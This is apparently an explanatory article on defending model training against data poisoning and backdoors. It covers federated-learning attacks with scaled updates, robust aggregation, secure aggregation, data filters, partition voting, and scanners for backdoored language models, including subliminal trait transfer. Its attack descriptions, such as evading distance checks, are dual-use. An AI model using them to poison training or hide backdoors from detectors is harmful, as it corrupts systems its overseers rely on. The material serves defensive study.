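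This calculation assumes that honest annotators make no mistakes, that the software assigns recordings at random, and that dishonest annotators cannot choose which ones they get. Taking the majority of three labels would give a false label with probability 0.6%, which is higher than when two annotators must agree, but fewer recordings would need a further decision.

Labelling everything twice doubles the cost. Having a second person check only the recordings labelled "truck" would be cheaper, but it would miss this attack, which labels trucks as "car". A company worried about trucks therefore also has to check the recordings labelled "car", which make up 84% of the dataset.

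In another version of the idea, one person proposes a change to the dataset, and two others must approve it before the software computes a new tag. If each reviewer overlooks a wrong label with probability q = 10%, and their mistakes are independent, both overlook it with probability q² = 1%. Of 48 wrong labels, an average of about 0.5 would get through, and the chance that at least one does is about 38%.

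Reviewers are often not independent. The second may see that the first has already approved a label and agree without listening to the recording. If this happens for a share c of the records, the probability that both miss a wrong label is

c·q + (1 − c)·q²

| Share of records on which the second reviewer copies the first | Chance that both miss a wrong label | Average number of 48 wrong labels that pass |
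| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 10% | 4.8 |

If the second reviewer copies the first on a fifth of the records, the number of wrong labels that pass nearly triples. The company can reduce copying by hiding the first reviewer's answer. Other causes of shared errors are harder to remove. For example, both reviewers may follow the same forged instruction or use labelling software that displays "truck" and saves "car", in which case the second approval adds almost no protection.

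Separate keys can enforce the rule. Each reviewer tags the record with a different key, and the training program requires valid tags from two people. One person with two accounts could still make both tags, so somebody has to check that the accounts belong to different people. Digital signatures are safer here, because the program that checks the tags holds both keys, and anyone who controls it could forge both approvals.

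Neither independent labelling nor a second approval helps against clean-label poisoning. Two honest people who look at one of the altered frog pictures will both correctly call it a frog. For such pictures q is 100%, and so is the chance that both reviewers approve.

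## Authenticated participants who send harmful updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the training data never leaves the participants, and the server receives only the updates they send. The company running the training therefore can't have two people check every label, as it could if it held the data itself. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google trains next-word suggestions for its Gboard keyboard this way, and that Apple does the same for Siri's speech recognition.

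### One round of training

Suppose a company wants to train its spam filter on the emails on its customers' phones without collecting them. Each round has four steps:

1. The server picks m participants at random and sends them the current model, G.
2. Each participant trains the model briefly on its own emails, which gives a local model Lᵢ.
3. Each participant sends back its update, the difference uᵢ = Lᵢ − G.
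4. The server adds the average update to the model: G_new = G + (u₁ + … + u_m)/m.

The server then starts the next round with G_new, and training can take thousands of rounds.

The server can agree on a separate key with each participant at registration, so that no participant can forge another's tags. It can then require each update to carry a tag computed over the sender's name, the round number and the update itself. The server then rejects updates from outsiders, updates altered on their way to it, and copies of last week's update, which have the wrong round number. But a registered phone that malware has taken over will compute a valid tag for any update the malware produces. The server cannot check such an update by repeating the training, because it does not have the emails it was trained on.

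Registration limits how many keys one attacker can get. Without that limit, one person could open a thousand accounts and send a thousand updates with valid tags. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a company has solved this problem before it starts federated learning.

### One scaled update against four honest ones

Suppose five participants each send an update for a single parameter, and the updates are averaged. Four are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The fifth is an attacker who wants to lower the parameter by 3. The attacker can do this by sending −19, which makes the overall average (4.0 − 19)/5 = −3. Sending −3 would only bring the average down to (4.0 − 3)/5 = 0.2.

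To make the average equal t, the attacker has to send m·t − S, where S is the sum of the other updates. The attacker usually doesn't know S, but late in training the honest updates nearly cancel, so m·t is close enough. In this example they don't cancel, but sending 5 × (−3) = −15 would still lower the parameter by 2.2, compared with the intended 3.

Giving each participant less weight doesn't help, since an attacker can compensate by sending a larger update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one attacker.

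### The experiments of 2018

Two research groups used scaled updates in 2018 to plant hidden errors in a jointly trained model. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) simulated 100 participants, 10 per round, who trained an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. These features served as the trigger, so nobody had to alter a picture later. The attacker trained on a mixture of ordinary and mislabelled pictures and multiplied the resulting update by 100.

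One attacker taking part in one round was enough to raise the attack success rate immediately to almost 100%. The rate then fell gradually, and accuracy on other pictures did not drop. The success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three pictures per backdoor, so it is weak evidence of how well the backdoor would work on other green cars.

Their second model predicted the next word in a sentence. The participants were about 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". An attacker who controlled 8 participants (0.01%) achieved an average success rate of 50%, although the server would select one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds. Attackers who only poisoned their own training data needed far more participants. Bagdasaryan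 and colleagues put the number at 400 in one passage and at 2.5% of participants (about 2,000) in another.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) trained a model with ten participants, who had similar data and all took part in every round. One participant tried to make the model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker, and multiplied its update by ten. After the third round, the joint model gave the wrong answer with high confidence, and it still learned to classify other clothing well. When the attacker didn't multiply its update, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture in its training data had no effect.

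A server could have noticed this attack by checking each update's effect on accuracy and its distance from the other updates. Applied alone, the scaled update made the model much worse on ordinary pictures, and its distances from the other updates were unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues then had the attacker alternate between training for the wrong answer and training to make the update look ordinary. This version passed both checks in almost every round.

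### Clipping, medians and Krum

The simplest defence limits the size of each update. The size of an update u is usually its norm ‖u‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server picks a bound M and replaces u with

u / max(1, ‖u‖/M)

which leaves small updates alone and shrinks large ones to size M. With a single parameter, the norm is the absolute value. If M is 1.5, the four honest updates stay the same, −19 becomes −1.5, and the average is (4.0 − 1.5)/5 = 0.5. The attacker has halved the honest participants' progress but not reversed it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows M and sends the largest update allowed, which is a sensible assumption for a defender too.

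*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested this defence against backdoors. Without a bound, a single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round. Multiplying an update by 30 made a model read handwritten 7s as 1s, and multiplying one by 100 made another model classify green cars as birds. Bounds of 4 and 5 stopped these attacks. Against an attacker who took part in every round, bounds of 1 and 5 worked and barely reduced ordinary accuracy.

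Other defences discard extreme values instead of shrinking them. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values that participants send for each parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example, the sorted values are −19, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4. The median is 0.9, and the trimmed mean with one value dropped from each end is (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.87.

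Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the m participants are malicious. For each update, it adds up the distances to the m − f − 2 nearest others, then uses only the update with the lowest total. Suppose f = 1 and five participants send 0.9, 1.0, 0.7, 1.4 and −19. The server counts the two nearest updates, so the total for 0.9 is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The totals for the others are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 39.6, so the server uses 0.9. It compares every pair of updates, so doubling the number of participants roughly quadruples the work.

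| Rule | Change to the parameter | What it assumes about attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | −3.0 | There are none |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 0.5 | No fixed limit, but the damage grows with their share |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | No more of them than the values dropped at each end |
| Median | 0.9 | Fewer than half of the participants |
| Krum | 0.9 | At most (m − 3)/2 of the participants |

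Once attackers are the majority, they define what looks normal, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out, so no rule that relies on the majority can work. This applies to the participants in each round as well as to the whole population. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten participants per round, the attackers have only a 0.16% chance of making up at least half of a given round, but about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 rounds.

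These rules are also weaker against backdoors than the table suggests. If the attacker in the example sends 0.95, Krum chooses that update because its total distance is only 0.1. An update of 0.95 is harmless here, but an update to millions of parameters can be close to the others overall and still change the few parameters that matter for one picture. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment, Krum chose the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, although it should tolerate up to three attackers among ten participants. With the median, the model gave the attacker's answer with about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds, and the attacker did not have to scale the update. Both rules' guarantees concern whether training produces a good model, and a model with a backdoor can still perform well on all other inputs.

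### Honest participants with unusual data

Suppose a parameter matters only for Welsh emails, which two of five honest participants receive, and the five updates to it are 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5. If the server uses the average, which is 2, the model learns something about Welsh spam, but if it uses the median, which is 0, the model learns nothing about it, however many rounds it trains. The median excludes the two honest updates just as it would exclude two malicious ones, and the server cannot distinguish the two cases using the updates alone.

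*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the easier case in which all honest data comes from the same source. If m participants have k examples each and a share α of them is malicious, the error of the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

α/√k + 1/√(k·m)

Recruiting more participants shrinks the second term but not the first, which depends on the attackers' share.

For Krum, the variety of the honest updates sets the limit. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves, for a slightly modified version, that the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most

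6 · (1 + f/(m − 2f))

times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. With five participants and one attacker, the factor is 8. If the honest updates lie ten times as far apart, the possible squared error is 100 times as large.

The loss of accuracy can be severe even without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on an image task with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean each reached 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which repeats Krum's selection and averages the chosen updates, reached 86.2%. Clipping or a trimmed mean is therefore a better starting point than Krum when participants have different data.

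### How many attackers to expect

Many studies assume that 20% to 50% of participants are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for systems that run on phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per device, buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. They consider it practical for an attacker to poison the data on up to 0.1% of devices, or to take full control of up to 0.01%. For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy, plus the cost of breaking into them.

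They then tested attacks designed to make the model worse in general, at these shares and with plain averaging:

| Task | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of participants with poisoned data | 0.01% sending harmful updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, which is generous given that one participant in 10,000 reduced accuracy by ten percentage points. Their results for simple defences are more convincing. With clipping or a similar rule, attacks by 1% of participants reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings.

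Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, which need fewer attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one with 8 participants in 80,000, or 0.01%, the proportion that Shejwalkar and colleagues call practical. The server therefore needs a defence even if attackers are rare.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 participants with different data, devices and connections, made 1% to 10% of them malicious and selected ten at random per round. Several attacks had worked almost everywhere in idealised tests, but their success here depended heavily on the dataset. On one set of hospital records, an attack aimed at rare inputs stayed effective while three others mostly failed. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate only at a setting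 where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which the model's owner would notice. On text and photos, several attacks still worked well.

Their argument depends partly on how often the server selects an attacker. With ten of 100 participants per round, a given participant has a 0.001% chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. But the same participant has a 99.5% chance of taking part at least once in 50 rounds, which is enough for an attack that needs only one round. Chen and colleagues did not allow attackers to scale their updates, because scaling visibly damaged ordinary accuracy in their tests, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found no such damage. Chen and colleagues' weak results for model replacement therefore apply to a version without scaling, the attack's most important step.

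Their "practical" range of 1% to 10% is also 100 to 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for full control of devices. Other recent studies test even higher shares. *XFED* (2026) tests 1% to 30%, including a simulation with 10,000 participants, and finds that the damage grows with the share. *FedFG* (2026) uses ten participants, one to three of them malicious.

It is hard to believe that 30% of participating phones would be malicious. But when ten hospitals train a model together, a break-in at one makes 10% of the participants malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such attacks are unlikely because such organisations have contracts with each other and professionals maintain their software. This is plausible, but they did not test it. An owner can get a better estimate by counting how many participants one intruder could control at once, for instance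 through a shared software supplier.

Many systems have no defence of this kind. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, and only three offer Krum or a related rule.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct parts of the private data used to compute it. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, in which the server learns the sum of the updates but no single one. Secure aggregation uses symmetric keys to hide individual updates rather than to detect changes to them.

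*DisAgg* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret key and expands it into a long list of random-looking numbers, called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose three participants have the updates 0.7, 0.9 and −19. The protocol needs whole numbers, so they multiply by ten and get 7, 9 and −190. They calculate modulo 1,000, keeping only the remainder after division by 1,000, and read results from 500 to 999 as negative numbers. Participants 1 and 2 share the mask 417, participants 1 and 3 share 853, and participants 2 and 3 share 264.

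| Participant | Calculation | What the server receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 + 417 + 853 | 277 |
| 2 | 9 − 417 + 264 | 856 |
| 3 | −190 − 853 − 264 | 693 |
| Sum | 7 + 9 − 190 | 826, which means −174 |

The server divides −174 by ten and by the number of participants to get the correct average, −5.8. It learns nothing about the individual updates from the numbers 277, 856 and 693.

If participant 3's phone loses its connection before sending, the masks 853 and 264 stay in the sum. Participants therefore split their secrets among the others beforehand, so that enough of them together can help the server remove the leftover masks. But if the phone was only slow, the server could use the recovered masks to read its late message. To prevent this, each participant also adds a private mask, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains.

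The original protocol less than doubles the amount of data sent and works even if a third of the devices drop out, according to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019). It also keeps updates secret if an attacker controls up to a third of the devices and can see everything on the server. This secrecy does not stop a participant from sending a harmful update. If every two participants share a mask, 1,000 participants form 499,500 pairs, so a later version has each participant share masks with only a few others. With 40 partners each, there are 20,000 pairs.

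Secure aggregation interferes with the defences from the previous sections. In the example, participant 3 sent −19, but the server sees 693, which looks no more suspicious than 277 or 856. Because the server cannot read individual updates, it cannot clip them, sort them or measure the distances between them. If the new model is bad, the server does not know which participant to exclude, even though every message carried a valid tag. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted in 2018 that secure aggregation makes their attack easier for this reason.

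The masked numbers still need tags. If someone changes 693 to 694 in transit, the sum changes by one, and the masks do not reveal the change.

### Proofs that a hidden update is small

A participant can prove that its hidden update is within a bound without revealing it. In the design by Lycklama and colleagues, the participant first sends a commitment to each number x in the update. A common form is

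com(x, r) = x·G + r·H

where G and H are now fixed public elements of a mathematical group and r is a random number. The commitment fixes x without revealing it. Commitments also add up, since com(x₁, r₁) + com(x₂, r₂) = com(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂), so the server can check them against the sum it recovers. The participant then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers have a norm of at most M. In the example, participant 3 could not produce such a proof for −19 if M were 1.5.

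Protocols differ in how they handle a failed proof. In the design by Lycklama and colleagues, the server must abandon the round, so one malicious participant can block training. An older protocol, ACORN-robust, can remove the cheater's update and continue, but with 1,000 participants this takes 9 to 13 exchanges between server and participants, and slow phones delay every one. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three exchanges, but each participant does about 1.6 times as much computation. That ratio relies on an estimate for ACORN-robust, which nobody had implemented.

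The proofs take longer for larger models. On a recent Apple chip, the proofs that *Armadillo* adds to the older ones took 0.49 seconds for an update of about 1,000 numbers and 7.0 seconds for about 16,000. The image classifier that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked in 2018 has 2.7 million parameters, so these extra proofs alone would take about 19 minutes per round if the time grew in proportion. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models on phones and similar devices, and they explicitly exclude large language models.

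A proof of size takes much less computation than a proof that the server has applied the median or Krum correctly to hidden updates, because sorting and comparing hidden numbers is computationally heavy. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a simpler filter, which excludes updates that point in a different direction from the rest. At the scale tested, the server can prove within minutes that it followed this rule, and accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under attack. The proofs protect participants from a dishonest server, but the server still sees every update. Lesaignoux and colleagues left out secure aggregation because solving all the problems at once was too much for one paper.

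For now, an owner often has to choose between inspecting individual updates and keeping them private. Ten hospitals that trust the server operator can let it inspect their updates and use a trimmed mean. A phone company that has promised not to look at individual updates can at most enforce a bound on each one, and only for a small model.

### Harm within the bound

Ma and colleagues note that, even with such proofs, malicious participants can still send any false update within the permitted range. The damage depends on whether honest participants' updates counteract the false ones.

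Suppose the parameter in the example affects only a rare kind of email that no honest participant receives. The four honest updates are 0. The attacker sends −1.5, the largest update allowed, and the average is −0.3. If the server selects the attacker in ten such rounds, the parameter falls by 3, as much as it fell in one round of the unbounded attack. If the parameter affected a common kind of email, honest participants would notice the growing error in their training, and their updates would undo much of the damage between rounds.

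In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, the bounds that stopped attacks on ordinary 7s and green cars were of limited use against attacks on rare inputs, such as 7s with a bar through the middle or planes in the colours of Southwest Airlines. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on small photos from 90% to 26%, but three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time. Adding a little random noise to the clipped updates helped only slightly against the Reddit backdoors.

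A smaller bound would slow the attacker down, but it would also slow down honest participants with unusual data, such as the two Welsh speakers, whose large updates are the only ones that teach the model about their emails.

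## Testing authenticated data and trained models for poisoning

A company that holds its own training data can examine every record, unlike a server in federated learning. The company should verify the tags first, so that it knows it is testing the data it will later train on. The tests examine the content of the records and do not use the secret key. Any of them can miss poison, mostly because an attacker who knows a test can prepare data that passes it.

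### Filters for unusual and repeated records

Poisoned examples often have to be unusual to have much effect. On the number line, the false example at 25 moved A's mean to 7 because it was so far from the genuine examples at 0, 1 and 2. A filter that measures each example's distance from its class mean would get 18 for the false example and at most 7 for the others. Removing the false example would return the boundary to 5.

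An attacker who knows the filter can choose less extreme values. Suppose class A has 3,000 genuine examples with a mean of 1, and the filter removes everything more than 6 away from the mean. Without the filter, about 273 false examples at 25 would move the mean to 3. With the filter, the attacker can do the same with 1,500 false examples at 7. The filter therefore forces the attacker to add more than five times as many false examples, but it does not prevent the attack.

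Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters for poisoned data, each set to remove the most suspicious 5% of every class. The first measures each example's distance from its class mean, and the second measures that distance only along the line between the two class means. The third flags examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly, the fourth flags those that depart from the dataset's main patterns of variation, and the fifth flags those far from their five nearest neighbours. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender used.

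They got past the nearest-neighbour filter by putting many poisoned examples in the same place. If an attacker adds six copies of the example at 25, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero and looks normal. The fifth-nearest neighbour of the genuine example at 0 is 10 away, so the filter would remove that one first. To get past the filters based on distance from a mean, they searched for the most harmful examples that those filters would accept. Looking for examples that the model fits badly is also unreliable, because a model that has learned from the poison can fit it well.

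The attacker in these experiments had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training method. All the models were simple linear classifiers, and the results varied widely between datasets. On photos of dogs and fish, one of the attacks raised the error rate from 1% to only 8%, and on handwritten 1s and 7s it had almost no effect. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. Filters are worth running because they take little computation and stop attackers who have not planned for them.

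None of the five filters checks for duplicates, although the new attacks concentrate the poison in as few as two places. A company can find exact copies by hashing each email's text and comparing the hashes. The record hashes in its manifest won't reveal copies if they also cover the record number, which differs between copies. The attacker can evade this check by changing one word in each copy, so the company should also look for groups of nearly identical texts. It will find many harmless ones, such as newsletters.

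### Label audits

A label audit compares each record's label with a second label. To get the second labels, the company can train a model on four fifths of its data, have it label the remaining fifth, and repeat this with a different fifth each time until every record is covered. People then check only the records where the two labels differ. This takes far less time than checking everything and finds more errors than checking a random sample of the same size, if the model is reasonably good.

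The weakness is that the model learns from the labels it is supposed to check. The network that Dahme trained on 48 false truck labels would probably reproduce nearly all of them. Most of the examples it flagged would be correctly labeled trucks, and a careless reviewer might change those labels to false ones. The company can avoid this by training the auditing model on older data that it has good reason to trust.

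Like a second human reviewer, an audit can't find clean-label poison, because the labels are right.

### Clusters in a model's internal responses

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find suspicious examples from a model's internal responses. The company trains a trial model on the data, feeds it all the examples with a given label, and records the numbers that one of the last layers computes for each example. It then sorts the examples into two groups by how similar these numbers are.

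Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a digit-recognition network by training it on examples labelled "8" that included both genuine 8s and 7s with a few bright pixels in the corner. The network labels both as 8, but it detects the shape in one case and the bright pixels in the other, so its internal responses can fall into two separate groups. If one group has 5,000 images and the other 500, a person who looks at twenty from the smaller group will quickly notice the pixels.

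Honest data can also form two groups. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the middle, and a network may respond differently to those images, so someone has to look at the images before deleting them. The method also works poorly when very few images are poisoned. If 20 of 5,000 images are poisoned, the two largest groups may reflect an ordinary difference in handwriting, with all 20 inside one of them. Raw text for a language model has no class labels to sort by.

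### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

Some training data can change a model's behaviour even though a careful reader would find nothing wrong with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". When they fine-tuned another model on these numbers, it sometimes took on the same trait and began answers with "Purrfect!", although the data never mentioned cats.

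The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two smaller open models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter instead of all the model's parameters. The effect may therefore depend on how a company trains its models, which is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning procedure.

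Outlier filters and label audits have nothing to detect in such data, but the company can use provenance. If each record's tag also covers the name of the model that generated the record, the company can exclude everything from a model it doesn't trust, however harmless the numbers look.

### Comparing data sources

Authenticated provenance also lets a defender test all the data from one source together. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, divide the training data by origin, such as by sensor or user account. For each source, they train one model with its data and one without, and compare the two on a small set of trusted examples. If the model is more accurate without the source, they discard all of its data.

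A group of bad examples has a more visible effect than any one of them, and the method needs one comparison per source instead of one per example. The recorded origins must be correct, because an attacker who can relabel records can spread the poison over honest sources. A tag over each record and its origin prevents this if the attacker doesn't have the key.

They tested the method in simulations with an attack meant to make a simple classifier worse overall:

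| Examples per device | Share of devices compromised | No filter | Filtering by source | All poison removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The percentages are the classifier's accuracy. Filtering raised accuracy a lot when the attack was strong but lowered it in the third row, probably because the method discards a source after any drop in accuracy, however small. With 120 trusted examples, a single additional error can cause the method to discard all of an honest device's data. In one experiment, the method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no filter and about 280 to remove nearly all the poison. A company could also require a minimum drop in accuracy before it discards a source.

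Baracaldo and colleagues describe a version for companies that have no trusted examples. It sets aside half of each source's data for testing. When it evaluates a source, it removes that source's data from both the training and test sets, because a dishonest source's test data can make its poisoned training data look useful. In a small simulation with 200 genuine and 30 false examples, removing the false ones from the training data alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%. Removing them from the test data too raised it to 93%. The researchers left a fuller evaluation of this version for later.

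The method assumes that sources act independently. If two accounts each supply enough poison for the whole attack, removing either one leaves the attack intact, so both pass the test. The method can also miss a single source that plants a backdoor. A backdoor barely affects ordinary accuracy, so the model scores no better without that source unless the trusted examples happen to contain the trigger.

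### Voting among separately trained models

Besides trying to filter out the poison, the company can limit how much influence any one example has. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each example to assign it to one of k parts of the dataset. The company trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input.

Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose there are 250 models, of which 150 vote for "truck" and 60 for "car", while the other 40 are split among the remaining classes. To change the answer, an attacker has to turn "truck" votes into "car" votes. After 45 changes, the vote is 105 to 105. In general, the answer is safe from

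r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. The number t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class that comes first in the list. If "truck" comes first, the answer is safe from 45 changes, and if "car" does, from 44.

An altered example counts as two changes because altering it can move it from one part to another and so affect two models. The 45 insertions or deletions therefore correspond to only 22 altered or relabelled examples.

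The hash doesn't have to be cryptographic or secret. For images, the researchers add up the pixel values, so an attacker could easily choose which part a poisoned image goes into. The guarantee still holds because it already allows for the worst possible choice. But training has to be deterministic, with the examples sorted and the random seeds fixed, or a model could change its vote even when its own data hasn't changed.

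The price is accuracy, since each model learns from a small fraction of the data:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes that at least half the test images withstand | Total training time on one GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
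| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Small photos | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photos | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

For digits, the guarantee is strong and the loss of accuracy is moderate. For photos, the vote is wrong about 30% of the time even with 50 models, and for half the images the guarantee covers at most nine changes among 50,000 training examples. Going from 50 models to 250 makes both figures worse, because the individual models become too weak to agree. The example's margin of 150 to 60 would be unusual for this dataset. The company also has to run every model for each new input, although it can train them in parallel.

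Results are much better when the company trusts its images and doubts only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the images, using only the labels in its own part. With 250 models, the vote was right on 90.3% of the small photos, and for half the test images it withstood 124 changed labels. A flipped label counts as one change here because it doesn't move the image to another part. A company is in roughly this position if it collects and tags its own images and then sends them to an outside firm for labelling.

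Rare classes remain a problem. If the 182 trucks in Dahme's training set were spread at random over 250 parts, nearly half the models would be trained without any trucks. The guarantee that the poison can't change the vote would still hold, but the vote would often be wrong for trucks.

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the individual models learn from as little data as any method can. The approach is impractical for large language models because each part of the training data would have to be big enough to train a useful model.

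### Tests by class and searches for triggers

Once the model is trained, the simplest test is to measure accuracy separately for each class, since overall accuracy can hide the failure of a rare one. The test set has to contain enough examples of that class. If a model recognises 90% of trucks and is tested on 20, it will usually get between 15 and 20 right by chance, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed. If it is tested on 200, it will usually get between 172 and 188 right. The company may have to collect more examples of trucks for the test set.

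Finding a backdoor requires searching for inputs that the company hasn't thought of. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign almost any picture to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that suggests a backdoor. For example, it might take changes to a hundred pixels to make a model read almost any digit as a 3, but only four to make it read almost any digit as an 8. The method works well for triggers that are small patches but can miss those spread over the whole picture.

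IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, spent several years comparing ways to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, judge that trigger search was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger, though it takes a lot of computation. Statistical analysis of the parameters was faster but worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison. Methods developed for images often failed on text until the teams did substantial extra work.

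Finding a trojan does not prove that an annotator or anyone else attacked the model. Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which develop when a model learns a false shortcut from honest data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. The owner should still fix these, because an attacker can exploit them too.

A search also doesn't necessarily find the trigger that the attacker planted. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), a search on backdoored language models mostly produced garbled strings unrelated to the real triggers. On 712 harmful questions, the average attack success rate of these strings was less than 5% lower than that of the real triggers. The owner therefore can't remove a backdoor by blocking the string that the search found.

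### Scanners for language models

Nobody can test a language model on every possible text, so recent scanners use clues to narrow the search for a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three. Backdoored models tend to reproduce pieces of their poisoned training data, including the trigger, when prompted with the special markers that normally separate chat messages. When the trigger is in the input, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the text, and the output becomes much more predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

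The scanner collects text the model has memorised, cuts it into short pieces and ranks the pieces by how strongly they produce the other signs. It needs the model's parameters but no knowledge of the attack. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always leads to the same output and advises using it with other defences.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method for owners who can only send a model prompts and read its answers. The owner feeds each answer back in as the next prompt and looks for signs that a backdoor has become active. The study compares this with sending the same prompt repeatedly.

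*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger in the suspect model's parameters, without running the model. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. All fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares these scores with those of about five clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger".

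| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner | Parameters | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Feeding answers back | Prompts and answers | 23 times in 1,067 rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |
| Repeating one prompt | Prompts and answers | 10 times in 1,200 rounds | 0 in 1,200 rounds |
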